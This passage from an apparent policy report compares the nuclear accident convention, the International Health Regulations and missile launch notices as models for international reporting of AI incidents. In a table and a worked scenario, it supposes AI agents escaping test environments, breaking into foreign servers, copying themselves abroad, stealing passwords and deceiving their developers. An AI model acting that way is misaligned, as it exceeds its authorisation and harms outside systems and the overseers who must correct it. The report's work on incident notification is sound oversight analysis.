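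The sender could also delay the notice. Sending it a month after the start of the example run would leave two months, enough time for another government to ask questions but less for thieves to prepare. Alternatively, the sender could submit a digital fingerprint before the run, a short code computed from the full declaration, and release the declaration afterwards. The recipient could then confirm that the declaration was written in time and that nobody had changed it, but would have no details to act on during training.

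These protections make verification harder. Inspectors cannot visit a site if they don't know where it is, and they cannot compare power use with a run whose dates are secret. A neutral recipient might partly solve this by receiving the full details and telling the other parties only that a notice had arrived and which range it fell in. The agency in MIRI's earlier draft would have told them even less, which would reassure a rival only if the rival trusted the agency's judgement completely.

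Such an agency would also hold the training plans of every major developer, so intelligence services would have a strong reason to break into it. It could limit the damage from a breach by not collecting code, data or details of method, which it doesn't need to record that a run will take place. MIRI's draft asks for code and data because its inspectors would have to approve the run. A simple notice would need only the size range, the planned dates and a contact who can answer questions. The location could be held back until both sides had agreed on inspections.

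## Nuclear accidents: the notification convention of 1986

Since October 1986 a treaty has required governments to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could endanger people in other countries. It provides for no inspectors or penalties. But radioactive material drifts across borders, and other governments can measure it, so they sometimes learn of an accident even if the country responsible says nothing. That is how other countries learned of the Chernobyl accident, which led to the treaty.

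### How Chernobyl became known

The accident at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine began at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986 (Malone, *The Chernobyl Accident*). On Monday morning, workers arriving at Forsmark, a nuclear power station in Sweden, set off the radiation monitors at the entrance. Staff also found contamination on cars, on the ground and in puddles, but the plant's own systems showed no sign of an accident, according to *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986), presented to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that autumn.

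The Swedes first suspected a leak at Forsmark and evacuated everyone not needed to run the plant safely, according to SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*. They soon measured raised radiation levels all along the east coast, which meant the source was elsewhere (Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*).

Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing had happened. At 9 p.m. on Monday, almost 68 hours after the accident began, a Moscow newsreader delivered a four-sentence statement, which Time printed in full. The newsreader confirmed an accident and a damaged reactor but did not say when the accident had happened or how much radiation had escaped. According to UPI (1986), it was the first nuclear accident the Soviet Union had acknowledged, and a White House spokesman said the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic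 channels.

### Four months to a treaty

Governments had considered a binding agreement after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. They expected negotiations to take a long time and settled for voluntary guidelines first, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). The IAEA issued its guidelines on reportable events in 1985, a year before the Soviet government stayed silent about Chernobyl.

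Governments moved fast after Chernobyl. The IAEA's board called for a treaty on 21 May 1986, and experts from 62 countries drafted it in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. It needed only three states' consent, followed by a 30-day wait. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

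The nuclear convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

### What a government must report, and to whom

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the treaty's 17 short articles. Article 1 lists the facilities and activities that count:

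- any nuclear reactor "wherever located";
- plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, and sites that manage radioactive waste;
- the transport and storage of fuel and waste;
- radioactive materials for farming, industry, medicine and research, and for generating power in space objects.

The convention applies whether a government or a private company runs the facility. A government must report an accident when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty therefore applies without proof of harm, but each government decides for itself whether a release could matter abroad.

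The government must then send two messages. The first, sent "forthwith", tells the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. The second, sent "promptly" after that, gives details such as the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather and any protective measures. The government has to send only the information available at the time, but must add to it as the emergency develops. Under a rule like this one, OpenAI could not have justified its delay in the Medicare case by saying that it was still checking the facts.

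The IAEA forwards the first message to all parties and its own members, and sends the details to any that ask. Each party must name a contact point that is always available. The IAEA did not start its emergency response system until January 1989, when it also gave governments a manual of procedures (IAEA, 1990). The United States and China could likewise open their AI channel first and work out the procedures afterwards.

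Article 6 requires a government to respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable", when affected countries ask for further information. But this duty applies to a state that is already providing information about an accident, so it gives neighbours little to rely on if a government denies that any accident took place.

The convention requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, so states can disagree about how soon they must report. Nobody has a right to inspect the site, and the treaty sets no penalty for failing to notify. If consultations don't settle a dispute within a year, a party can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of this when it joins.

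### Weapons accidents and Italy's objection

A dispute over nuclear weapons nearly prevented an agreement. Iran proposed that the convention cover weapons and weapons tests. Until the day before the final session, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may" report accidents outside the main list. The Soviet, American, British and Chinese delegates all said their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily, though some limited this to accidents with effects abroad.

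Italy's delegate objected to the trigger for notification because it let the country where the accident happened judge whether the release might cross a border and whether it could matter for safety in another country. He wanted governments to report any significant release until it was clear that other countries were safe.

Italy, Austria and Switzerland also proposed a second trigger, which would have required a government to report any release that led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. This would have been harder to evade, because a government that has evacuated a town cannot easily claim to have thought the release was trivial. The other delegates did not adopt it.

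### Fukushima, 2011

Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, the day an earthquake and tsunami knocked out its cooling systems. Within days, television viewers around the world had seen explosions at the plant, and within about two weeks monitoring stations across the northern hemisphere had detected radioactive particles from it. Japan could not have hidden the accident, so its prompt report is weak evidence of how governments behave when they might be able to conceal one.

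Follow-up information was weaker. In early April the plant's operator began releasing thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had not received proper notice. The convention requires updates at "appropriate intervals", which a government under pressure can interpret loosely.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

On 2 October 2017 an Italian laboratory told colleagues across Europe that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in nuclear reactors, in the air in Milan. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, reports that nobody had detected it in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. The Italians used the Ring of Five, an informal network of laboratories that now covers 22 countries. Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories also reported ruthenium-106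 later that day.

The IAEA asked 43 countries on 7 October for their measurements and any known source. Of these, 36 sent measurements, and all of them said that no event on their territory could explain the cloud (Nuclear Engineering International). Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, said there had been no incidents at any of its sites. In November the Russian weather service disclosed that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak, a large nuclear complex in that region, immediately denied being the source. Russian officials later suggested that a satellite's power source had burned up in the atmosphere, but several space organisations found that no satellite was missing.

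European scientists could narrow down the source without Russia's help. The French radiation institute, IRSN (2018), collected 368 measurements from 161 air-sampling stations and divided a map of Europe and western Russia into a grid of 720 possible sources. For each one, it calculated the release that would best explain the measurements, given the winds and rain, and compared the predicted concentrations with the measured ones. More than 40 per cent of the predictions came within a factor of two of the measured value for sources between the Volga and the Urals, but the share fell below 20 per cent for sources towards western Europe.

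The cloud contained almost no radioactive substance except ruthenium, whereas a damaged reactor would have released many. Masson and colleagues therefore concluded that it probably came from a plant that reprocesses used fuel. Hopp, Zok and colleagues then measured the stable forms of ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna (*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, 2020). The proportions matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor and did not match plutonium production for weapons. The team named Mayak as the most likely source and thought this was probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian reprocessing.

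Even so, Russia could argue that it had no duty to report the release. IRSN calculated that a person who breathed air with one becquerel of ruthenium-106 per cubic metre for a whole year would receive half the recommended annual limit for the public. The highest reading in Europe, in Romania, was 0.176 becquerels per cubic metre. Two days at that level would give a person about one two-thousandth of the annual limit, which does not seem to be of "radiological safety significance". An operator could not have been so sure during the release, because it would not have known exactly where the wind would carry the cloud or whether rain would wash it out over a city.

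Outsiders learned of the event within about ten days of the first Russian readings, but they needed months to identify the region and almost two years to publish strong evidence against one plant. They still have no confirmed cause. A Russian institute invited foreign experts to join a commission, which met twice in 2018 and reached no joint conclusion. European regulators asked to take measurements on site and did not receive a positive answer, according to a 2017 statement by ENSREG, their joint body.

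### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site near the White Sea killed at least five people. Rosatom said two days later that the accident had involved "isotopic power sources". *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that after the IAEA contacted Russia, the emergencies ministry replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use. The ministry added that radiation in the region was at its natural level.

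Whether Russia's first argument works depends on what exploded. The convention covers radioactive power sources in space objects but does not mention those in missiles, so one in a missile would probably fall outside it. But the convention covers any reactor "wherever located" and does not limit this to peaceful ones. On 21 August a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm that the test involved a nuclear-propelled missile, and the University of Vienna (2019) noted a later report of isotopes that pointed to a reactor accident. Russia could still rely on its second argument, because no duty arises if nothing significant could have crossed the border.

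The CTBTO, which monitors the ban on nuclear tests, said on 10 August that four of its own stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion (The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors Went Silent Following Rocket Explosion*, 2019). The two Russian stations nearest the site stopped sending data that same day, according to The Independent. By 13 August only two of the seven Russian stations that detect radioactive particles were still transmitting, though two more had resumed by the 20th. Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues", and a deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

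The stations may have had technical problems. But each country operates the CTBTO stations on its own territory, so the Russian ones could not provide independent detection of a Russian accident. In 2017 the ruthenium had reached filters in about 30 other countries, where Russia did not control the equipment. The outage made outsiders more suspicious. American analysts used satellite images and ship-tracking data to conclude that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered missile.

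### Which AI incidents leave a trace abroad

Physical traces can partly replace trust. In 2017, European governments could establish without Russia's help that a radioactive release had happened, roughly where it came from and that their own citizens were safe, but they had to rely on Russia to learn the cause and whether it might happen again. Some AI incidents also leave traces in other countries, but others never reach beyond the developer's own computers.

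| AI incident | Possible trace in another state | Who could find it without a report |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a foreign server | Access logs, new or altered files | The server's operator |
| An agent copies itself to rented computers abroad | Unusual programs, traffic and bills | The cloud company |
| A released model deceives users or helps with an attack | The model's answers, or damage from the attack | Users, researchers and victims |
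| An agent evades its controls but stays on the developer's network | None | Nobody abroad, unless an employee talks or a spy finds out |
| A test reveals a dangerous ability in an unreleased model | None | Nobody abroad, with the same exceptions |

A trace is useful only if somebody looks for it, as Hugging Face did and Services Australia did not.

Digital traces are also harder to recognise than radioactive ones. Ruthenium-106 is normally absent from the air, so even a tiny amount is a warning, whereas criminals and automated scanners probe public websites all the time. Isotopes carry evidence of the reactor that made them, and nobody can alter it once the cloud has gone. An intruder can delete logs or connect through a server in a third country, and many organisations erase old logs to save space.

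Governments could improve their chances fairly cheaply by keeping access logs for longer, as the laboratory in Vienna kept its filters, and by having their security teams compare unusual intrusions, as the Ring of Five compares air samples. Countries without AI developers may need help with this. Under the nuclear convention, the IAEA must, on request, study a radiation monitoring system for a party that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty.

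Better monitoring would not reveal an accident that stays inside a laboratory. Other states could check some facts about a training run from chip counts and power use, but they could not tell from these whether a model had deceived its developer. A notification trigger copied from the nuclear convention would not cover such an accident, because nothing has crossed a border. It might also not have required a state to report the Medicare intrusion, which crossed a border but caused little harm.

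The trigger that Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed in 1986 would suit AI better. Governments could agree to report whenever a developer stops a training run, shuts down an agent or withdraws a model because the AI system acted outside its authorisation. Staff would remember the decision and the company would have records of it, so a government would find it harder to claim later that it had seen nothing worth reporting. A developer might avoid these measures to escape reporting, so the rule would also have to cover any unauthorised access an agent gains to an outside system, whether or not the developer stopped the agent.

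## Disease outbreaks: the International Health Regulations

Under the nuclear convention, each government judges for itself whether a release could matter abroad. For disease outbreaks, the International Health Regulations of 2005 give officials a written test of four questions and allow the World Health Organization (WHO) to question a government based on a newspaper article. The regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026).

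### Why the earlier rules failed

Diplomats first met in 1851 to coordinate defences against cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* explains that the system that grew out of their meetings was based on two promises: states would report disease on their territory, and other states would limit health measures that hurt trade.

WHO issued its own version of the rules in 1951 and gave them their present name in 1969. By the 1980s governments had to report only cholera, yellow fever and plague, so they had no duty to report Ebola or an unknown pneumonia. WHO also depended on official reports and could do little about a rumour until the government concerned confirmed it.

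States often broke the promise about trade. Peru lost hundreds of millions of dollars after it reported cholera in 1991, as other countries turned away its food and tourists stayed away. India lost well over a billion dollars after it reported plague in 1994. WHO could not enforce either promise. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, governments that kept quiet about outbreaks justified their silence by pointing to what had happened to countries that had reported theirs.

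WHO began revising the rules in 1995, after these two outbreaks and one of Ebola in Zaire, according to *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*. The work went slowly until the emergence of SARS, a new and severe respiratory disease. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, China reported 300 cases on 11 February 2003 and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002. That delay of 87 days was about as long as Australia waited to hear of the Medicare intrusion. SARS reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people.

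The first reports of SARS came from phone and internet messages in Guangdong province and from ProMED, an email service that health workers use to share news of outbreaks. The Transparency Policy Project says these reports prompted WHO to question China. WHO's members adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and the regulations took effect in June 2007.

### Four questions and a 24-hour deadline

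A government must always notify WHO of smallpox, wild polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other events that might concern other countries, its officials answer four questions, which appear in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024):

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
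- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If officials answer yes to any two of the questions, the government must notify WHO. They do not need a diagnosis, and the cause makes no difference, so a chemical leak can qualify. Non-binding examples attached to the questions broaden the test. Officials may call an impact serious before anyone is ill if the disease could cause an epidemic. They may also treat requests for information from foreign officials or international media as a sign that restrictions are likely.

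Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, not within 24 hours of the first suspicious case. The regulations require governments to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but they set no such deadline for assessing a particular event. India, the United States and New Zealand proposed one during negotiations over amendments, according to a compilation by WHO (2023), but the article that governments adopted does not include it.

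In Britain, the office that deals with WHO gets approval from the health department and reports a listed disease within 24 hours of confirmation, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. Laboratory confirmation can take days, but officials may talk to WHO about a strong suspicion before then.

### When a government says nothing

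WHO can act on reports from journalists, laboratories or other states. It must first ask the government concerned to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide whatever information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the government refuses the offer and the danger is great enough, WHO "should" tell other states what it knows (the wording was "may" before the latest amendments).

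Governments that report get some confidentiality in return. WHO tells other states, in confidence, what they need to know to protect themselves, but otherwise withholds a government's report until, for example, it declares an emergency or confirms international spread. Unofficial informants have less protection, because WHO may keep a source confidential only where it can justify doing so. A hospital doctor who fears her government might therefore say nothing, and so might an employee of an AI company under a similar rule.

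Other states may impose stricter measures than WHO recommends. They must base these measures on science and the available evidence, and choose nothing more restrictive than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well. A state that blocks travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot overrule it. A dispute goes to arbitration only if both states have agreed to it.

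### What the evidence says about delay

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) covers 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified since 1996. The estimated median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery was 23 days, and to the first public communication about it, 32 days. The median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008, according to one of the researchers in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*.

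It is harder to say whether the 2005 regulations caused the improvement. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the data to 347 outbreaks and compared those before and after June 2007, when the regulations took effect. The rate of discovery was 84 per cent higher afterwards, but splitting the data at June 2005, two years earlier, showed a larger improvement. The rate of public communication rose by 18 per cent, which could be due to chance.

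These figures measure openness in general better than government honesty. Kluberg and colleagues counted an outbreak as public once ProMED or the press had reported it, even if the government had said nothing. Outbreaks that a government hid successfully never entered the data. A study of bird flu and H1N1 influenza, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, comes closer to measuring government honesty because it looked at the time gap between ProMED's reports and WHO's. It found a smaller gap after the adoption of the 2005 regulations and in countries with more civil liberties, although a sharp fall in 2003 may have distorted the result.

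Governments may report outbreaks late because their laboratories are weak or because they prefer to wait. In *Concealing Disease*, the political scientist Catherine Worsnop compared these explanations using data on how quickly outbreaks were reported between 1996 and 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness also causes delays. Governments have reason to be wary of reporting, since about a quarter of states restricted trade or travel in response to H1N1 in 2009, and about a quarter did so over Ebola in 2014. If Worsnop is right, better laboratories alone will not ensure prompt reports, because a government may detect an outbreak sooner and still keep it quiet.

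Meningitis reporting in Africa is a rare case with evidence on both punishment and reward. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examined reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After a 1987 outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported meningitis. After another large outbreak in 1996, an international scheme began supplying vaccine to countries that reported, and some countries that had not been reporting started to. Both times, reporting changed in the direction expected from the incentives, but surveillance was also changing over the same years, so the scheme may not explain all of the increase.

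### The first weeks of COVID-19

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, published a chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in 2021. On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan sent hospitals urgent notices about patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked, a Chinese news site reported them, and ProMED passed the story on. WHO staff saw it on 31 December, along with a public bulletin from the commission, and asked China for verification on 1 January.

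Chinese officials gave WHO details of 44 cases on 3 January, about two days after the request, although the regulations allow only one day. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January. An unofficial report had led to a worldwide warning in under a week. During SARS, WHO issued its global alert on 12 March 2003, about a month after China first reported cases, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

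Later information took longer to come out. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January, but officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting, eight days earlier. It also criticised the many governments that did little in February.

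WHO could use a leaked notice to force China to discuss the outbreak, but to find out how the virus spread it needed patient records and contact tracing from Wuhan, which only China could supply. The same limit would apply to an AI incident, because the evidence needed to explain it would remain in the developer's logs.

The panel wanted WHO to have the power to publish information on dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Governments did not give it either power in the amendments they agreed in 2024.

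### How other countries treated the states that reported Omicron

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Scientists had collected the earliest known sample on 9 November, so they sequenced it and recognised the danger within 15 days. Botswana had also found the variant and reported it promptly.

Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the next day. By 28 November, WHO had counted 56 countries with travel measures against the variant. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries, including several that had not found any cases. Omicron was already in Europe by then, and Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing the country for good science. The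 bans also weakened the surveillance that had produced the warning, because the cancelled flights delayed deliveries of the chemicals South African laboratories needed to sequence more samples.

The governments that imposed the bans could say they had little information and needed time to prepare hospitals, and the regulations let states act on incomplete evidence. But it is difficult to see why a ban should cover a country without known cases and not a European country that had them. The regulations gave South Africa little help beyond letting it ask for consultations and letting WHO ask the other governments to reconsider. The American ban ended on 31 December, after 32 days, long before the three-month review was due.

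South Africa reported anyway and has continued to share data. Its scientists had strong reasons to publish, and the variant would soon have turned up elsewhere. A government with more control over its laboratories might conclude from the episode that it should withhold such findings.

### The amendments, and the American exit

The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most parties. The list of events that officials must assess using the four questions now explicitly includes clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, clearly a response to Wuhan. WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing international emergency. Each state must name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A state hurt by another's travel or trade measure can ask WHO's director-general to arrange consultations.

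The amendments also created a committee of all the parties to oversee implementation. It must be "non-adversarial, non-punitive", so a state that reports late can expect advice from it but no penalty.

The United States had supported a 48-hour limit on assessment, but in July 2025 it rejected the finished amendments, a day before the deadline. The Trump administration argued that they threatened American sovereignty, though WHO's recommendations remain non-binding under the amended text. The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice.

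The amendments do not apply to a state that rejected them in time. It is less clear whether the older version still binds the United States, because the regulations contain no clause on what happens when a member leaves. American officials can still report an outbreak and would have good reasons to. But other governments can no longer be sure they have a legal right to be told.

### Sharing pathogens in return for vaccines

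A country that reports an outbreak may also have to hand over samples. Companies elsewhere may then use them to make vaccines that the country cannot afford. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories for this reason. In 2011, governments agreed a framework for influenza under which manufacturers sign contracts with WHO to provide some of their products in a pandemic.

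The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, at least half as a donation. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until an annex on how the exchange works is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

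Negotiators disagree most about who has to promise something before using pathogens' genetic sequences. Developed countries want companies and researchers to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries object that nobody could then trace a vaccine back to the data behind it, so they would have no guarantee of a return for sharing (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). When talks resumed in September, most of their regional groups called for binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

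The delegates had not agreed which pathogens the annex would cover or which laboratories and databases would take part, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Governments now aim to have one ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

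### An AI intrusion put to the four questions

The US-China channel still has no agreed trigger, and the International Health Regulations offer a model that officials could adapt quickly. Suppose an unreleased agent that a developer is testing in country A leaves its test environment and copies staff passwords from a hospital's booking server in country B. No patient misses an appointment, and the hospital doesn't notice the intrusion. A week later, the developer finds it in its logs and tells its government.

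| Question in the health regulations | Country A's likely answer | Wording that would suit an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | No, the hospital kept working | Could the same behaviour cause serious harm on a more important system? |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Arguably not, since agents have broken into many systems in 2026 | Did the system act outside its authorisation? |
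| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Arguably not, since the agent did not copy itself | Has the system reached another country's computers, or could other copies of it do so? |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Perhaps, if B might block the developer's models | Has a foreign government or organisation asked about the event? |

With the health wording, A could answer yes to only one question and stay silent. With the new wording, it would answer yes to three and have to report. The word "unusual" most urgently needs replacing, because an AI agent's hundredth break-in may be more worrying than its first, whereas diseases that become common usually have their own treatments and routines.

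B would reach a different result if its hospital noticed the intrusion first. Its officials would see an unknown intruder from abroad with stolen passwords. Even with the health regulations' wording, they could easily answer yes to the questions about unusual events and international spread. The government that knows the cause would thus have the weaker duty to report. A list of events that always require notice, like the one for smallpox, would reduce this problem. It might include an agent copying itself to outside computers without permission or gaining access to the controls of a power grid.

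The regulations also require a state to report events "within its territory". State A could say that the break-in happened in B, and B cannot report what it has not seen. An AI rule should cover events elsewhere that are caused by systems run from a state's territory. The health regulations have a similar, separate duty to report evidence of a risk abroad, seen in exported or imported cases, within 24 hours where practicable. For AI agents, reporting events abroad would have to be the main duty.

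The deadline should run from the first evidence. OpenAI spent about 30 days checking facts before it wrote to Australia, and a deadline that ran from the end of the assessment would have allowed that. If a government had 48 hours to assess an event and 24 hours to report it, the notice would have been due on 14 August 2026, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email. One notice could cover all the intrusions by the same model during the same test, to keep the number of notices manageable.

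Two governments could also copy WHO's use of unofficial reports without creating an international body. Each would promise to answer the other's questions, even those based only on a press story or a cloud company's logs.

They would also need to address the problem that arose over Omicron. If B blocks every model from A's developers after an honest report, A will be slower to send the next one. B could promise to give reasons within 48 hours and to review the block after two weeks rather than three months, because a developer may repair its software in days. The meningitis reports suggest that a reward would do more to encourage reporting. A country that hands over logs from its hospitals could receive free copies of the detection tools developers build from them. The terms should be in a contract before the logs leave the country, because a hospital in B will be unable to tell afterwards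 which company's product they improved.

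## Missile launches, nuclear forces and military exercises

Officials know when their country will test a missile because they set the date, but a rival may not be able to tell that the launch is a test. Early-warning satellites detect a launch within minutes but cannot show whether the missile carries a dummy warhead or a nuclear one, and an intercontinental missile can reach its target in about half an hour. A rival might mistake an unannounced test for an attack and fire back, so advance notice protects the country that sends it as well as the one that receives it.

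A launch notice works only if it reaches the people watching the radar. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of launch notices by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), reports that in January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile attack from American submarines. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

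### The launch agreement of 1988

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before any missile launch that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. In 1988 they extended this to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. According to the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviet side accepted the idea on a Sunday and handed over a draft very similar to the American one. The foreign ministers signed the text two days later, and it took effect the same day.

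The sender must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. For a launch at sea, the sender names only the general launch area, which helps keep the submarine's position secret. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay for bad weather does not require another message. The sender does not have to explain the test's purpose or describe the missile's performance.

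The agreement does not provide for inspectors, but the other side would probably detect an unannounced launch with its satellites and radars. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruptions since 1988, although both governments keep most of the evidence confidential.

The messages travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which the governments agreed in 1987 to set up in Washington and Moscow. The centres work around the clock, staffed by translators and technical experts, and later took on the notices for most other arms agreements. On 11 September 2001, American officials used them to reassure the Kremlin that US forces had gone on alert for defence and not against Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Because the staff exchange routine messages all the time, they already know the equipment, the formats and each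 other when an emergency comes.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work side by side and share data from both countries' early-warning systems. A second agreement would have required notices before and after the launch of many shorter-range missiles. The plans stalled over money, liability, taxes and American missile defence, and the joint centre never opened.

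### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, adopted in 2002, is a politically binding agreement meant to make launch notices normal worldwide. Its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also exchange information on their missile and space programmes every year.

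The code has 145 members, but China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel have not joined. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), it sets no deadline for a notice and does not firmly define which missiles and rockets it covers. A member could therefore send a notice an hour before launch and claim to have complied.

Its record shows how one large member's failure to send notices can lead another to stop. The United States delayed its notices while it waited for the joint centre with Russia. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the Americans were not sending theirs. In 2010 the United States promised to announce its civilian space launches and most of its long-range missile tests, and a diplomat expected Russia to resume, according to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile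 launches*. The members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how completely either country has reported since.

### What New START added, and what outlived it

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged databases listing their missiles, launchers and bombers, with locations. In between, they notified each other of changes, such as when a missile moved from a base to a repair plant. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, so analysts could follow it from one message to the next.

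Under New START, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year to check these declarations. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Because the hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, they risked being caught if they gave a false figure for any of them. The two sides also exchanged recordings of flight data from up to five missile tests a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

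By February 2023 the United States and Russia had sent each other more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty, almost six a day, and carried out 328 inspections. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The United States responded by withholding its data, and from 1 June it stopped telling Russia the status and location of its missiles and launchers.

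The United States and Russia both continued the 1988 agreement. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said Russia would continue to announce its launches to avoid dangerous escalation, China Daily reported. When the United States tested a Minuteman III missile in November 2025, the Kremlin confirmed that it had received advance notice, according to CGTN (2025).

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits informally. Later that month, a senior American official denied that any such understanding existed. The duties to exchange databases and admit inspectors ended with the treaty. The launch agreement remains in force, as does the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), under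 which each side gives 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

Alberque and colleagues infer that the launch notices continued after February, mainly from the fact that neither government has accused the other of stopping. That is weak evidence, but in August nonproliferation.eu also described both countries as fulfilling the agreement. Each country still hears about the other's missile tests but no longer receives regular declarations of how many missiles the other has.

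### China: notice as a favour

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental ballistic missile into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It warned several governments, including the United States. Two months later an American defence official welcomed the warning and said Washington wanted a formal agreement on launch notifications (Aliyeva, 2024, *US wants to conclude agreement with China on notification of ICBM launches*). French Polynesia complained that it had received no warning, although the missile came down in its part of the ocean.

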